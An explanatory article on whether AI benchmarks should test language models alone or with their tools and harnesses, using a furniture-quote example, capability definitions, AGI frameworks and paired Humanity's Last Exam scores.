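# Judging AI models by what they accomplish with tools: economic usefulness and capability

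## What do capability, tools and economic usefulness mean?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) compare their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a rule for marking the result. Most of these models are large language models, which take in text, and often images, and produce text. A tester can mark a model's answers on their own, or connect the model to tools such as a search engine, a program that runs code and a store of notes, and mark what the model and tools accomplish together. People usually treat scores without tools as a measure of capability, and scores with tools as a guide to economic usefulness. The two kinds of score can rank the same models differently, and several terms used to discuss the difference have no agreed meaning.

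### One quote, step by step

A customer emails an office-furniture firm to ask what 40 chairs and 12 desks would cost. Suppose the firm gives an AI system the job of looking up the prices, applying the discount and sending a quote.

The *model* is the trained network. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input, and the same weights then serve every user. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open AI models, describes a model on its own as having no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. From the email alone, a model can produce a courteous and well-laid-out quote, but it would have to guess the prices because this firm's price list wasn't in its training data.

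A *tool* is an outside resource that the model can call. The firm supplies three: a program that reads the price spreadsheet, one that runs small calculations and one that sends email. "Call" is slightly misleading here. As Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, explains, the model never runs anything. It outputs a structured request, ordinary software carries the request out, and the result goes into the text that the model receives next. The job then runs like this:

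1. The software sends the model the firm's instructions (use the current list, take 5% off orders above $5,000), descriptions of the three tools, and the customer's email.
2. The model outputs a request for the chair and desk rows. The software opens the spreadsheet and returns $85 and $210.
3. The model outputs a line of code for 40 × 85 + 12 × 210, less the discount. The software runs it and returns $5,920 before the discount and $5,624 after.
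4. The model outputs the finished quote with a request to send it. The software waits for a manager's approval, sends the email and returns a confirmation.
5. The model outputs a closing message that contains no request, and the software ends the loop.

The *harness* is all the software around the model: its tools, its instructions, its memory between steps, and the rules for when it retries or stops. An *agent* is a model and its harness working on a task over many steps. Many papers say "scaffold" instead of harness. Others use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that executes them, and Hugging Face acknowledges that usage has not settled. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also uses the term "evaluation harness" for the software that hands out test tasks and marks them, which is not what harness means here.

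Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, give the loop a mathematical form. Call the state at step *t* sₜ: the history so far, the files, the remaining budget. A harness consists of three procedures, C, U and T, and on a task *x* it repeats

cₜ = C(sₜ),  aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ),  (oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(· | sₜ, aₜ; x)

until T(sₜ) signals a stop. C builds the text that the model receives, U carries out the model's output aₜ, collects the observation oₜ and updates the state, and T ends the run. The model enters only once, as π, the probabilities it gives to possible outputs. Everything else in the formula is harness, which is why Wang and colleagues treat an agent's score as a property of the pair.

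The procedure U matters because two firms with the same model could see quite different results. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) stress that the harness has to validate and run the actions a model proposes, and sometimes reject or repair them. If the model's request misspells a product code, one harness returns an error message and allows another attempt, while a cruder one crashes.

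Comparisons between models use two kinds of harness. A *standard harness* is minimal, and the tester applies it unchanged to every model. A *provider harness* uses features that a model's developer designed for that model. The choice may matter a good deal, because developers train models on particular tools. Anthropic reports that Claude calls tools in certain formats more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing, because it was trained on thousands of successful runs with those exact formats.

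### Four things that one score can show

Suppose the agent gets 70 of 100 such quotes right. "Right" should refer to the state of the world at the end of the run. Anthropic gives the example of an agent whose last message says it has booked a flight. The test is whether the reservation exists in the database. Even with this definition, readers can interpret the 70 in four ways, and each requires different additional facts.

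*Unaided capability* is what a model can do under a minimal interface, without outside tools. The agent's 70 is poor evidence of it. A better test would paste the price rows into the prompt and ask for the total. Even with the same weights, the result could vary with the wording of the prompt, the space allowed for working, or the randomness in how the software picks each word. Even a minimal interface also needs software besides the model. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) point out that the core of a language model only turns a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) into a score for each possible next token. Other software has to cut the text into tokens and choose among the scores. They cite an experiment in which cutting up the input differently significantly improved results on a set of abstract puzzles.

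*Attainable performance* is the best that a model could do with good elicitation and an ample budget. *Elicitation* is the effort that goes into getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, harness and budget. More elicitation raises the measured score without changing the model's weights, so a measured score is only a lower bound on attainable performance. Inventing a better tool can also raise attainable performance itself. Testers have begun to treat elicitation as an ordinary part of preparing a test. For example, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, groups elicitation experiments with the design of the test protocol.

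When an agent makes several attempts, its success rate depends on how they are counted. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of single tries. The chance that three tries all succeed is 0.75³, about 42%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%. The furniture firm benefits from the 98% only if somebody can tell which of the three quotes is correct.

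*Economic potential* is the value that a model with its available tools could produce if it were put to good use. It depends on facts outside the agent, such as how many quotes customers want, what an hour of a clerk's time costs, and whether firms keep their price lists in a form that software can read. If furniture buyers all moved to web shops with fixed prices, the potential of a quoting agent would fall. Benchmarks built from paid work are meant to measure economic potential, but their conditions vary. *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares three benchmarks whose tasks take people an average of 29, 2 and 7 hours. Two of the three allow web access.

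*Realised value* is what people and firms actually get from an AI system after all costs. A manager who rechecks every line of every quote may save no time. A cheaper subscription, a better-organised approval queue or more staff using the program would each raise realised value without any change to the model's weights or even the harness. Benchmark scores don't measure realised value, so it has to be worked out from the firm's own records.

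### Why "capability" is harder to define than "score"

A score is a count of successes on particular tasks under particular conditions, while a capability is what a model could do, including in cases nobody has tested. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* describes "benchmaxxing", in which developers deliberately chase high scores while their models lag at the abilities the benchmarks are supposed to measure.

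Harding and Sharadin argue that a model's success at a task doesn't prove it has the capability, and that failure doesn't prove it lacks it. A program that ignores its input and outputs random tokens will sometimes produce a correct answer by luck, and a model that fails under one prompt may succeed under another. Even reliable success can have the wrong source. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct answer is no evidence that the model can add. They also give real cases. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of logical inference largely by using three crude rules about sentence structure, and GPT-4 had memorised most of a dataset that researchers were using to test causal reasoning.

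Their own definition is that a model is able to do X if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X when aiming at X is the best explanation of that output. They call this aiming "trying", without implying that the model has a will. A tester can check for it by seeing whether the model's total changes when an emailed order goes from 40 chairs to 41, and stays the same when the email is reworded but the order is not changed. The tester discards answers that fail either check and counts successes among the rest, with less confidence when few answers remain.

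Under this definition, a model that refuses to write hate speech can keep the capability, because training has changed how often the model "tries" and probably not how well it would do. The definition also separates two effects of elicitation. Worked examples in a prompt help get the model onto the intended task, while instructions to reason step by step raise its chance of success once it is there. Harding and Sharadin admit that the definition has gaps. For translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so the test is hard to apply. And if training made a model refuse every time, most people would say the ability was gone, although it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried.

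The phrase "some set of background conditions" is hard to apply to tools. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its core function and count everything else as background, including outside systems that run its code. On that reading, a model that gets totals right only with a calculator is able to total an order. The behavioural test can detect a memorised answer, but it would not rule this model out, because the calculator's answer also changes with the quantity and not with the wording. Yet Harding and Sharadin also hold that software that stays fixed across all evaluations of a model may count as part of it, and that a sufficiently complex harness creates a new model. They regard the boundary as largely a matter of convention. That seems right, and it means that a claim about capability is incomplete until the tester has said what counts as part of the model.

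Some definitions are more statistical, which makes them easier to apply than a judgement about what best explains an output. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability when the probability of success, under a fixed computing budget, passes a threshold high enough to exclude lucky guesses. A memorised answer would easily pass this threshold, though. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for a stable pattern over groups of similar test items and draws no conclusion from a single failure.

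### Performance and competence

Much of this rests on an older distinction in linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested on that knowledge. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to image-recognition systems in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Infants drop their toys with no sign of expecting them to fall. But when researchers measured how long infants looked at a scene, which requires no control of the hands, the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support. They had the knowledge, but their clumsiness had hidden it. Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers taught one of them, Nim, sign language instead, and he still failed to acquire its grammar.

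Firestone draws three rules for fair comparison from work of this kind: limiting machines as humans are limited, limiting humans as machines are limited, or giving each the version of the task that suits it. Some networks had confidently labelled patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle". This looked absurd, but people who had to choose from the same short list of labels tended to agree with the networks more often than chance would predict. One gap remained under all three rules, in judging whether two shapes are the same. People find this trivial, but nine networks performed at or near chance.

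Harding and Sharadin extend the argument to comparisons between models. Identical conditions may hamper one model more than another, so to compare competence fairly, evaluators should look for the conditions that suit each model. This is a reason not to use a single standard harness, at least when measuring competence. HELM, a broad framework for evaluating language models, instead used the same prompts for every model, on the view that prompts are part of the user's behaviour.

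The analogy holds only partly for tools. Measuring where infants look removes an obstacle to showing what they know about physics without teaching them any, and an email program helps a model in the same way. But a price list supplies knowledge that the model's weights lack, and a calculator may supply a skill. When a tester adds tools and the score rises, the gain can therefore combine competence the model already had with competence the tools supplied. Testing the model with the price list pasted into the prompt and no other tools would partly separate the two.

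### Two invented models

In a hypothetical comparison, two models, A and B, attempt the same 100 office tasks. Without tools, A scores 50 and B scores 60. With the same tools and a standard harness, A scores 80 and B scores 75. With only 100 tasks, the five-point lead has a standard error of about six points if the two results are independent, so we assume that new sets of tasks have confirmed both gaps.

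| Question | What the scores answer |
|---|---|
| Which model gets more right without tools? | B, 60 to 50 |
| Which completes more of these tasks with these tools? | A, 80 to 75 |
| Which gains more from the tools? | A, 30 points to 15 |
| Which has the higher attainable performance? | Nothing yet: both need serious elicitation |
| Which has the higher economic potential? | Nothing yet: the tasks may not match the work that pays |
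| Which would earn the furniture firm more? | Nothing yet: price, checking time and the kind of error all count |

A's larger gain does not mean that A is better at using tools in general. Without tools, A may have failed mostly through arithmetic errors and B mostly by misreading requests, and a calculator helps only with the arithmetic. The totals also don't show which tasks had different results with tools. Of the 50 tasks that A solved alone, it may have solved as few as 30 with tools, if the harness made it fail the other 20 and the tools let it solve every task it had failed before.

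A's lead with tools was also measured in only one harness. B might score 85 in its own provider's harness, and people could then disagree about whether that is a fairer test of B or a test of its developer's software. Even a secure lead of 80 to 75 might not decide which model the firm buys. A's 20 failures might be plausible quotes with the wrong total, while B's 25 might be messages saying that the spreadsheet would not open. In that case, a clerk will catch all of B's failures, but the firm may have to honour some of A's incorrect quotes.

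## Should a benchmark test the model alone or the model with its tools?

The furniture firm can test the system it plans to buy. The designers of a public benchmark have a harder choice, because buyers, researchers and governments will all use the same scores. Some people favor testing the model alone because tools hide what a model lacks. Others answer that hardly anybody uses a model without a harness, so a benchmark should test the whole agent. Much of this debate has been about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do the range of mental work that people can do, but the arguments also apply to ordinary benchmarks.

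### How developers buy skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence. We can infer general ability from a person's skill at chess because nobody is born knowing the game, and somebody who can learn it can usually learn a good deal else. We can't infer the same from a machine's skill, because developers can write their own knowledge into a program, as the makers of the chess computer Deep Blue did, or train it on so many examples that it rarely meets anything new.

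Chollet's simplest example is a lookup table that pairs situations with suitable actions. When a new situation comes up, the program finds the most similar one in the table and repeats its action. With enough entries, such a program could master any video game for which developers can generate unlimited training data, but the extra entries would make it no better at anything else. He also cites OpenAI Five, a program that trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

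Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. To measure it, a tester has to know how skilled the system became across a range of tasks, how much knowledge it started with, how much experience it had, and how much the tasks differed from anything it had met before. The tasks also have to be new to the developers. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests, but its author had worked out how to solve them and coded the method into the program, so on Chollet's view its success showed the author's intelligence rather than its own.

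A harness gives developers another place to put their own knowledge. Suppose a programmer sees the quoting agent fail on split deliveries and adds an instruction to the harness explaining how to price them. The agent's score rises because of what the programmer learned. After fifty such instructions, the score might mostly measure how well the programmer understands the furniture trade. This is a good reason to distrust a high score from a harness built for the benchmark.

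Chollet's argument is a weaker reason to remove tools altogether. Developers can put task-specific skill into the weights as easily as into tools, for example by training a model on thousands of furniture quotes, and a test without tools would not detect this. Some tools, such as a calculator, also give no hint about how to approach an unfamiliar puzzle. So a tester could follow Chollet's advice fairly well by using new tasks and a standard harness that contains nothing specific to them.

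Some critics reject the definition itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, objects that ARC-AGI, the benchmark series that grew out of Chollet's paper, may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is more sympathetic but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning. Both could be right and the point about skill would still hold, since a lookup table is unintelligent on almost any definition.

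For economic usefulness, a concession by Chollet matters more. He accepts that performance on a task is the right measure if and only if people want nothing from the system except that it do the task as specified. A firm that receives only simple price requests meets this condition, so it has no reason to care how its agent acquired its skill. It will start to care when customers make different requests, such as sending photographs of their offices and asking what would fit.

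### Ten abilities and their workarounds

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a different case against tools. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and measures it with tasks adapted from psychologists' tests of people. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by giving people many kinds of test and working out statistically which results rise and fall together. The paper gives ten broad abilities a weight of 10% each. In people, reasoning about new problems predicts results on many other tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues did not want to assume that the same holds for AI.

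The scores published in October 2025 cover two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the scores are now mainly useful for showing how the method works.

| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
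| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The zeros for long-term memory storage come from tests of whether the AI remembers earlier material. A tester teaches the AI a cipher and gives it a name, or shows it a 3,000-word story or a phone number, then opens a new session after 48 hours' worth of other experience and asks for the material back. In another test, a user mentions a preference, such as always using the Oxford comma, and the AI has to follow it a week later without a reminder. The tester must switch off external tools for all of these tests and for those of commonsense, arithmetic and short-term memory for text.

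These rules reflect a worry about what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to make up for a serious weakness. For example, if a model has a large context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), a developer can paste in a whole codebase every time, so the model doesn't need to remember it from yesterday. This is expensive, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

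Their other example is search, where software fetches relevant passages and adds them to the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation). This reduces invented facts, but it also hides the fact that the model cannot reliably recall what it learned in training and has no memory of its own experience that it can update. A quoting agent with an excellent product search might still offer the same customer the wrong discount every week because it does not remember its earlier mistakes.

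The total score in "A Definition of AGI" can also mislead, as the paper acknowledges. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would be like a person with amnesia, so the paper recommends publishing all ten scores along with the total.

The ban on tools is selective. The tester allows search for questions about current affairs, which are worth 1%, presumably because training data can't include events that happen after training. This seems sensible. A calculator would invalidate a test of whether a model can do arithmetic, but a search engine is harmless when the test is whether the model can find out who is president.

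### Could a general intelligence fail the test?

Suppose an AI stores everything it learns in a separate database and recalls it as quickly and accurately as a person recalls a conversation. A tester who disconnects the database will record a zero for memory. A surgeon could produce much the same result in a person by removing the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories, but nobody would conclude that people in general cannot remember. A definition of AGI that requires a score of 100% therefore excludes any general intelligence that keeps some of its abilities in separable parts. The weaker claim that some AGIs would score 100% is probably true but does little to define AGI.

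Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this by saying that database retrieval, as engineers build it, is no substitute for the integrated memory that learning requires. But this is a claim about how well present databases work, and a tester could check it by rerunning the 48-hour and one-week tests with the agent's own notes switched on. If the agent applied last week's correction without a reminder, it would be hard to keep calling its memory an illusion. They also suggest that a real memory might take the form of an adapter, a small set of extra weights that training keeps adjusting. But an adapter is also an addition to the model, so they would need to explain why it counts as memory and a file of notes doesn't, beyond saying that the file is outside the model.

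Another objection is that the line between a workaround and an ability looks arbitrary. GPT-5 took the tests in a mode that can produce a long chain of written reasoning before an answer. This uses a strength in text to make up for a weakness in logic, which sounds much like a contortion, yet the testers allowed it. Long reasoning is expensive too, so expense can't be the difference. A defender can answer that the reasoning comes from the model's own weights and a search result doesn't. That distinction is clear, and a test of unaided capability depends on it. But anyone who relies on it is objecting to outside help rather than to contortions in general.

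In a paper six years earlier, Chollet had raised a third objection, warning against using lists of human abilities as a strict template for AI because psychologists still dispute the lists and they may be too centred on people. He also wanted tests of general ability to leave out whatever a system acquires through experience, such as reading and writing. That standard would probably also exclude general knowledge and mathematics, which together with reading and writing account for 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. So the two best-known arguments against counting skill with tools would lead to quite different benchmarks.

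### Nobody deploys a bare model

One reason to test the model with its tools is that people use them together. A customer of the furniture firm deals with an agent, and the agent's errors cost the firm money. *AlphaDiana* (2026), which presents a system for measuring agents, describes the model as the source of raw capacity and says the harness determines how much of that capacity the agent realises. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, reports that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changes around the model, such as lasting memory and better tool interfaces. A benchmark of the model alone would miss much of the improvement that users have noticed.

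Some abilities may appear only when a model is combined with its tools. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Hanabi, a card game in which players must cooperate without seeing their own cards. Models alone failed to coordinate, but they played reasonably well when a harness added explicit steps for reasoning and verification. The textbook also points out that an agent can keep and consult a map or a notes file instead of holding a complete picture of its surroundings in the model's internal activity. People can inspect such a file more easily than they can inspect weights.

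A critic can object that a combined score doesn't show how much the model and the harness each contributed. If an agent's score rises by ten points after an update, a reader can't tell whether the developer trained a better model or wrote a better harness. To address this, *When Agents Fail* (2026) proposes running each model in several harnesses and each harness with several models, because a harness that suits one model may work poorly with another. But this is expensive, and it still produces scores for pairs rather than for a model alone.

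Scores for agents also go out of date quickly, because companies change their harnesses often. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) recommends giving the harness its own version number and recording every change to it. Some agents can now modify their own harnesses during a task, so the model's name no longer identifies the tested system. A model's weights stay the same until somebody retrains them, which is an advantage of testing the model alone when tracking progress over several years.

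*Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) argues that a test should include the agent's surroundings as well as the model and its tools, and calls the unit that matters the "agent-in-environment". This is right for an agent that works among other people's files and emails, but it makes results even harder to apply to other settings. In *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, Sean Trott suggests the more modest remedy of using different names for the model and the software built around it. Then a company that adds a memory database can report that its software tool has a memory, without implying that the language model does.

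### People have instruments too

Human performance also depends on tools. A reader commenting on Benjamin Todd's essay *Do we already have AGI?* (2026) pointed out that a mathematician with pencil and paper is far more capable than one without, and that Mathematica, a program for doing mathematics, adds a good deal more. If a benchmark compares an AI with "a human expert", the result could depend heavily on which tools the expert had.

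In *Levels of AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) leave open whether the people a model is compared with should have tools. They suggest that it may depend on the task. To decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the driver it would replace. By the same reasoning, a model doing a furniture clerk's work would be compared with a clerk who has a spreadsheet.

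One objection to testing models with their tools is that schools take calculators away in some examinations to find out what pupils have learned. Morris and colleagues themselves mention driving tests as a case where people may reasonably want no automation. Human practice therefore doesn't favour either side in general, but it does show why unaided skill can matter even when the tools are always there. A clerk who can estimate a total will notice when the spreadsheet returns $592 for an order that should cost nearly $6,000. A model that can't estimate the total will put the wrong figure in the quote, however good its calculator is.

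### Is the model ever really alone?

Supporters of whole-system tests also argue that testing the model alone is artificial. Developers now train models to use tools, as Anthropic does with Claude. Van Duijn and colleagues describe how the harness lets the agent act, collects feedback on the results, and may use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions, to change how the agent behaves. If such training has shaped the model's weights, removing the harness puts the model in a situation its developer did not prepare it for, and some of its failures will come from not adapting to that situation.

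The strength of this argument depends on the model. Van Duijn and colleagues note that feedback from tasks changes a model's weights only if developers train it further on records of those tasks, and outsiders often can't tell how much of this training a developer has done. The argument is also limited because it favours testing a model in the harness it trained with. That harness is usually the provider's own, which makes it harder to compare providers fairly.

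Artificial conditions can be informative, as they were with Firestone's infants. A test without tools can be informative too, if the tester knows which ability it isolates. But it would be a mistake to treat the result as the model's natural or true level.

### What "capabilities" and "potential" settle

Morris and colleagues examined nine definitions of AGI and proposed six principles for a good one. People on both sides of the argument about tools can find support in these principles.

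Under the principle of "capabilities, not processes", testers should judge what a system can accomplish and ignore the mechanism. Morris and colleagues introduced the principle to set aside matters such as whether a machine is conscious or thinks as people do. It doesn't settle whether testers should count the capabilities of the model alone or of the model with its tools. It may appear to favour testing with tools, because if a price quote is correct, it shouldn't matter whether the total came from the model's weights or from a calculator. It may also seem to conflict with the complaint about contortions, since a workaround that reliably works is a way of accomplishing something.

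Even people who say that processes don't matter need to know which part of a system did the work. "Levels of AGI" makes this distinction in its table of examples. It lists calculator software as narrow and "non-AI", and it also labels Amazon Mechanical Turk "non-AI", although that service can handle a general range of tasks by passing them to human workers. Similarly, if a harness included a tool that forwarded every difficult question to a human expert, the agent would accomplish a great deal, but hardly anyone would credit the AI with it.

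"Potential, not deployment" means that a system can qualify as AGI by demonstrating its abilities, before anyone sells or uses it. Morris and colleagues wanted to keep legal, social and ethical obstacles out of the definition. The principle separates economic potential from realised value, and supports using benchmarks rather than sales figures as evidence of what AI can do. It is close to neutral on whether to test a model with tools. It requires a demonstration, and a model can't demonstrate a task like sending a quote without some way to send email, though one could argue that a harness belongs to deployment and that potential lies in the model.

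A third principle, "ecological validity", more clearly supports testing with tools, because it favours tasks that resemble what people value in real life. It is also hard to reconcile with the principle of judging only potential. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an image generator, as "Expert" because its pictures were better than most people can draw. But they said it might only be "Competent" in practice, since most users found it too hard to write good prompts, and concluded that benchmarks should approximate deployed rather than idealised performance. To follow both principles, a benchmark would have to publish the best result and the typical user's result separately.

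### Notebooks and minds

Philosophers debated a version of this question before language models existed. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers described a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to remember in a notebook and always consults it. Under their parity principle, if something outside the head does a job we would call mental inside it, that thing is part of the person's mind. Van Duijn and colleagues compare the notebook to the logs and stored facts that an agent's harness adds. *The Library Theorem* (2026) goes further and treats a model with an indexed file system as "a different cognitive system", because the files do the same job as a larger context window. The paper counts the files as an extension only when the model uses them instead of answering from its weights.

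The usual objection is that this confuses depending closely on something with having it as a part. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) calls this confusion the "coupling/constitution fallacy" in a discussion of language and AI. The price list doesn't price anything, even though the quoting agent's output depends on it at every step.

Defenders can reply by requiring more than dependence, but they disagree about what else to require. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) proposes speed. An agent can read a store inside its own process in about 100 microseconds, so that store can count as its memory, whereas a store across a network takes about 110 milliseconds and remains a tool that the agent consults. This boundary seems doubtful, since a person who needs a moment to recall a name has still remembered it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which discusses people who use AI, points to an older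 condition, that the user must endorse the notebook's contents automatically. People who use AI well check its answers, so by that standard they only consult it. A careful agent that checks its search results would fail the condition too.

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) connected an OpenAI model to a store of 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words in total. When a user asks a question, an app finds the passages closest in meaning to it and adds up to 20 of them to the prompt. The system can answer questions about Clark's philosophy without further training of the model, but Smart, Clowes and Clark concluded that it does not qualify as an extended AI system.

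Benchmark design depends little on whether the notebook is part of the man's mind. Either way, a doctor can usefully ask what he remembers without it, and his family needs to know whether he can live alone with it. The parity principle is more useful for challenging inconsistent rules. A tester who would accept memory stored in extra weights should have a reason for rejecting a file that does the same job equally well.

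### Does a missing harness count against a model?

In early 2026 some people argued that models already had the raw intelligence for AGI and only needed the right harness. Todd answered that the models themselves seemed to lack some of the necessary skills. He added that even if only the harness were missing, building it is a large part of the challenge, so if nobody has built it, we don't yet have AGI.

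The second answer is hard to fault as a claim about what exists, because no firm can employ an agent that somebody might build next year. It also agrees with Morris and colleagues, who require a demonstration. Without some such rule, it is too easy to claim that a model "could" do a task. For example, almost any model could play excellent chess with a harness that passes each position to a chess program.

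A score for the model with its tools works less well as a judgement on the model than on the whole system. Suppose an agent that prepares price quotes scores zero because no one has written the program that reads the price spreadsheet. A programmer with no special knowledge of quoting writes it in an afternoon, and the score rises to 80. The new program improved the system but left the model's weights unchanged, so it would be odd to conclude that the model had been incapable of the work before.

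Whether a model should be marked down for failing without a harness seems to depend on how much work the harness would take to build and how much of the task it would do. Chollet argues that developers can give a system skill through built-in knowledge or training data, which hides how well the system itself generalizes. Similarly, if engineers have to build a new harness for each kind of job, the generality is largely theirs, and the model's failure without one should count against it. If one simple harness would work for thousands of jobs, we learn little about the model from its failure without it. An agent that can write the missing harness itself deserves even more credit for the result, but it still has to show that it can.

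Testers can investigate Todd's other answer, that the gaps are in raw skill. He expected GPT-5.4 in a harness to improve on GPT-5's result in *A Definition of AGI*, especially on memory, but very much doubted that it would reach 100%. Whether the memory score could rise at all depends on the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues require testers to disable external tools, giving internet search as the example, but it is unclear whether an agent may keep a file of its own notes. Running the tests with and without a harness would show which gaps a harness can close. A gap that remains in several good harnesses is more likely to be in the model, though a better harness might still close it.

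It is also risky in practice to assume that a model can't do a task just because nobody has built the harness it needs. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a restrictive harness can artificially cap what a model achieves. A safety tester who finds that a model can't carry out a dangerous task with today's tools has learned little about what it will do with better ones, so the tester needs to estimate the most the model could do.

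### Which purpose needs which test?

A firm that wants an agent for a fixed job should test the agent it would use, in conditions as close as possible to its own. The case for testing models alone is consistent with this, because Chollet accepts task performance as the measure when the task is the goal. People who forecast the effects of AI on jobs also need results with tools, since workers have tools and any AI that replaced or assisted them would have them too. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation.

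Developers who want to improve a model need to test it both with and without its tools. If the quoting agent keeps forgetting a customer's discount, giving it a notes file may be the quickest fix. But they will then have to test the next version of the model without the file to learn whether it remembers any better.

A software company choosing a model to build its own product on should test each candidate in a harness like the one it plans to build, because it will use neither the bare model nor the provider's complete agent. It should also try at least one other harness, in case the first happens to suit one of the models.

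Restricting tools makes the most sense when researchers want to know how general a model's abilities are. They need tasks that are new to both the model and its developers, and a harness that contains no advice about those tasks. They can then add tools one at a time to find out what each contributes.

Results without tools also matter where tools will be unavailable. If a hospital keeps its computers off the internet for security, a model there can draw only on its weights and the hospital's own files, so a score achieved with web search would probably overstate how well the model will work for the hospital's doctors.

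## How much does a model gain from web search and code execution?

Developers sometimes test a model twice on the same questions, once with tools and once without. Many of the published pairs of scores come from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 academic questions with short or multiple-choice answers. The Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI and a consortium of contributors presented it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They wanted a harder test because models already scored above 90% on popular ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, each question has a clear answer but "cannot be quickly answered via internet retrieval".

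People use Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) to test both what a model knows and how well it searches. Scale AI's official leaderboard excludes tools, which is one reason the video-call company Zoom set up *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*. In February 2026, Anthropic listed HLE under "Agentic search" in the technical report on one of its models.

### Ten pairs of scores

Developers sometimes publish only a model's score with tools, so readers can't tell how much the tools added. Scores with and without tools are available for ten models from 2026.

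The scores for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's tests. All Things How gives both scores for Opus 4.8, gmagazine gives both for Opus 5, and LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* gives both for each of two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The other two rows each combine two sources. GPT-5.5's score without tools comes from There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam*, and its score with tools comes from LLM Reference. Fable 5's score without tools comes from Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5*, and its score with tools comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The last column is the gain divided by the percentage of questions the model missed without tools.

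| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain (points) | Gain as share of questions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37.8% | 51.5% | 13.7 | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 52.1% | 12.3 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
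| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3% | 64.7% | 8.4 | 19% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.0% | 63.8% | 4.8 | 12% |

Models that score higher without tools tend to gain fewer points from them, but they also have fewer missed questions left to recover. As a share of the questions missed without tools, the gain is between 16% and 22% for seven of the ten models, and the downward trend is much weaker. Fable 5's small gain may be partly due to mixing sources, since OpenAI's figure for Opus 5 with tools is 1.1 points lower than gmagazine's.

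These shares allow a rough estimate of a model's score without tools when its developer gives only the score with them. Suppose a new model scores 75% on HLE with tools. If the tools let it answer between 12% and 30% of the questions it would otherwise have missed, it would score about 64% to 72% without them. That eight-point range is too wide to be much use for comparing models.

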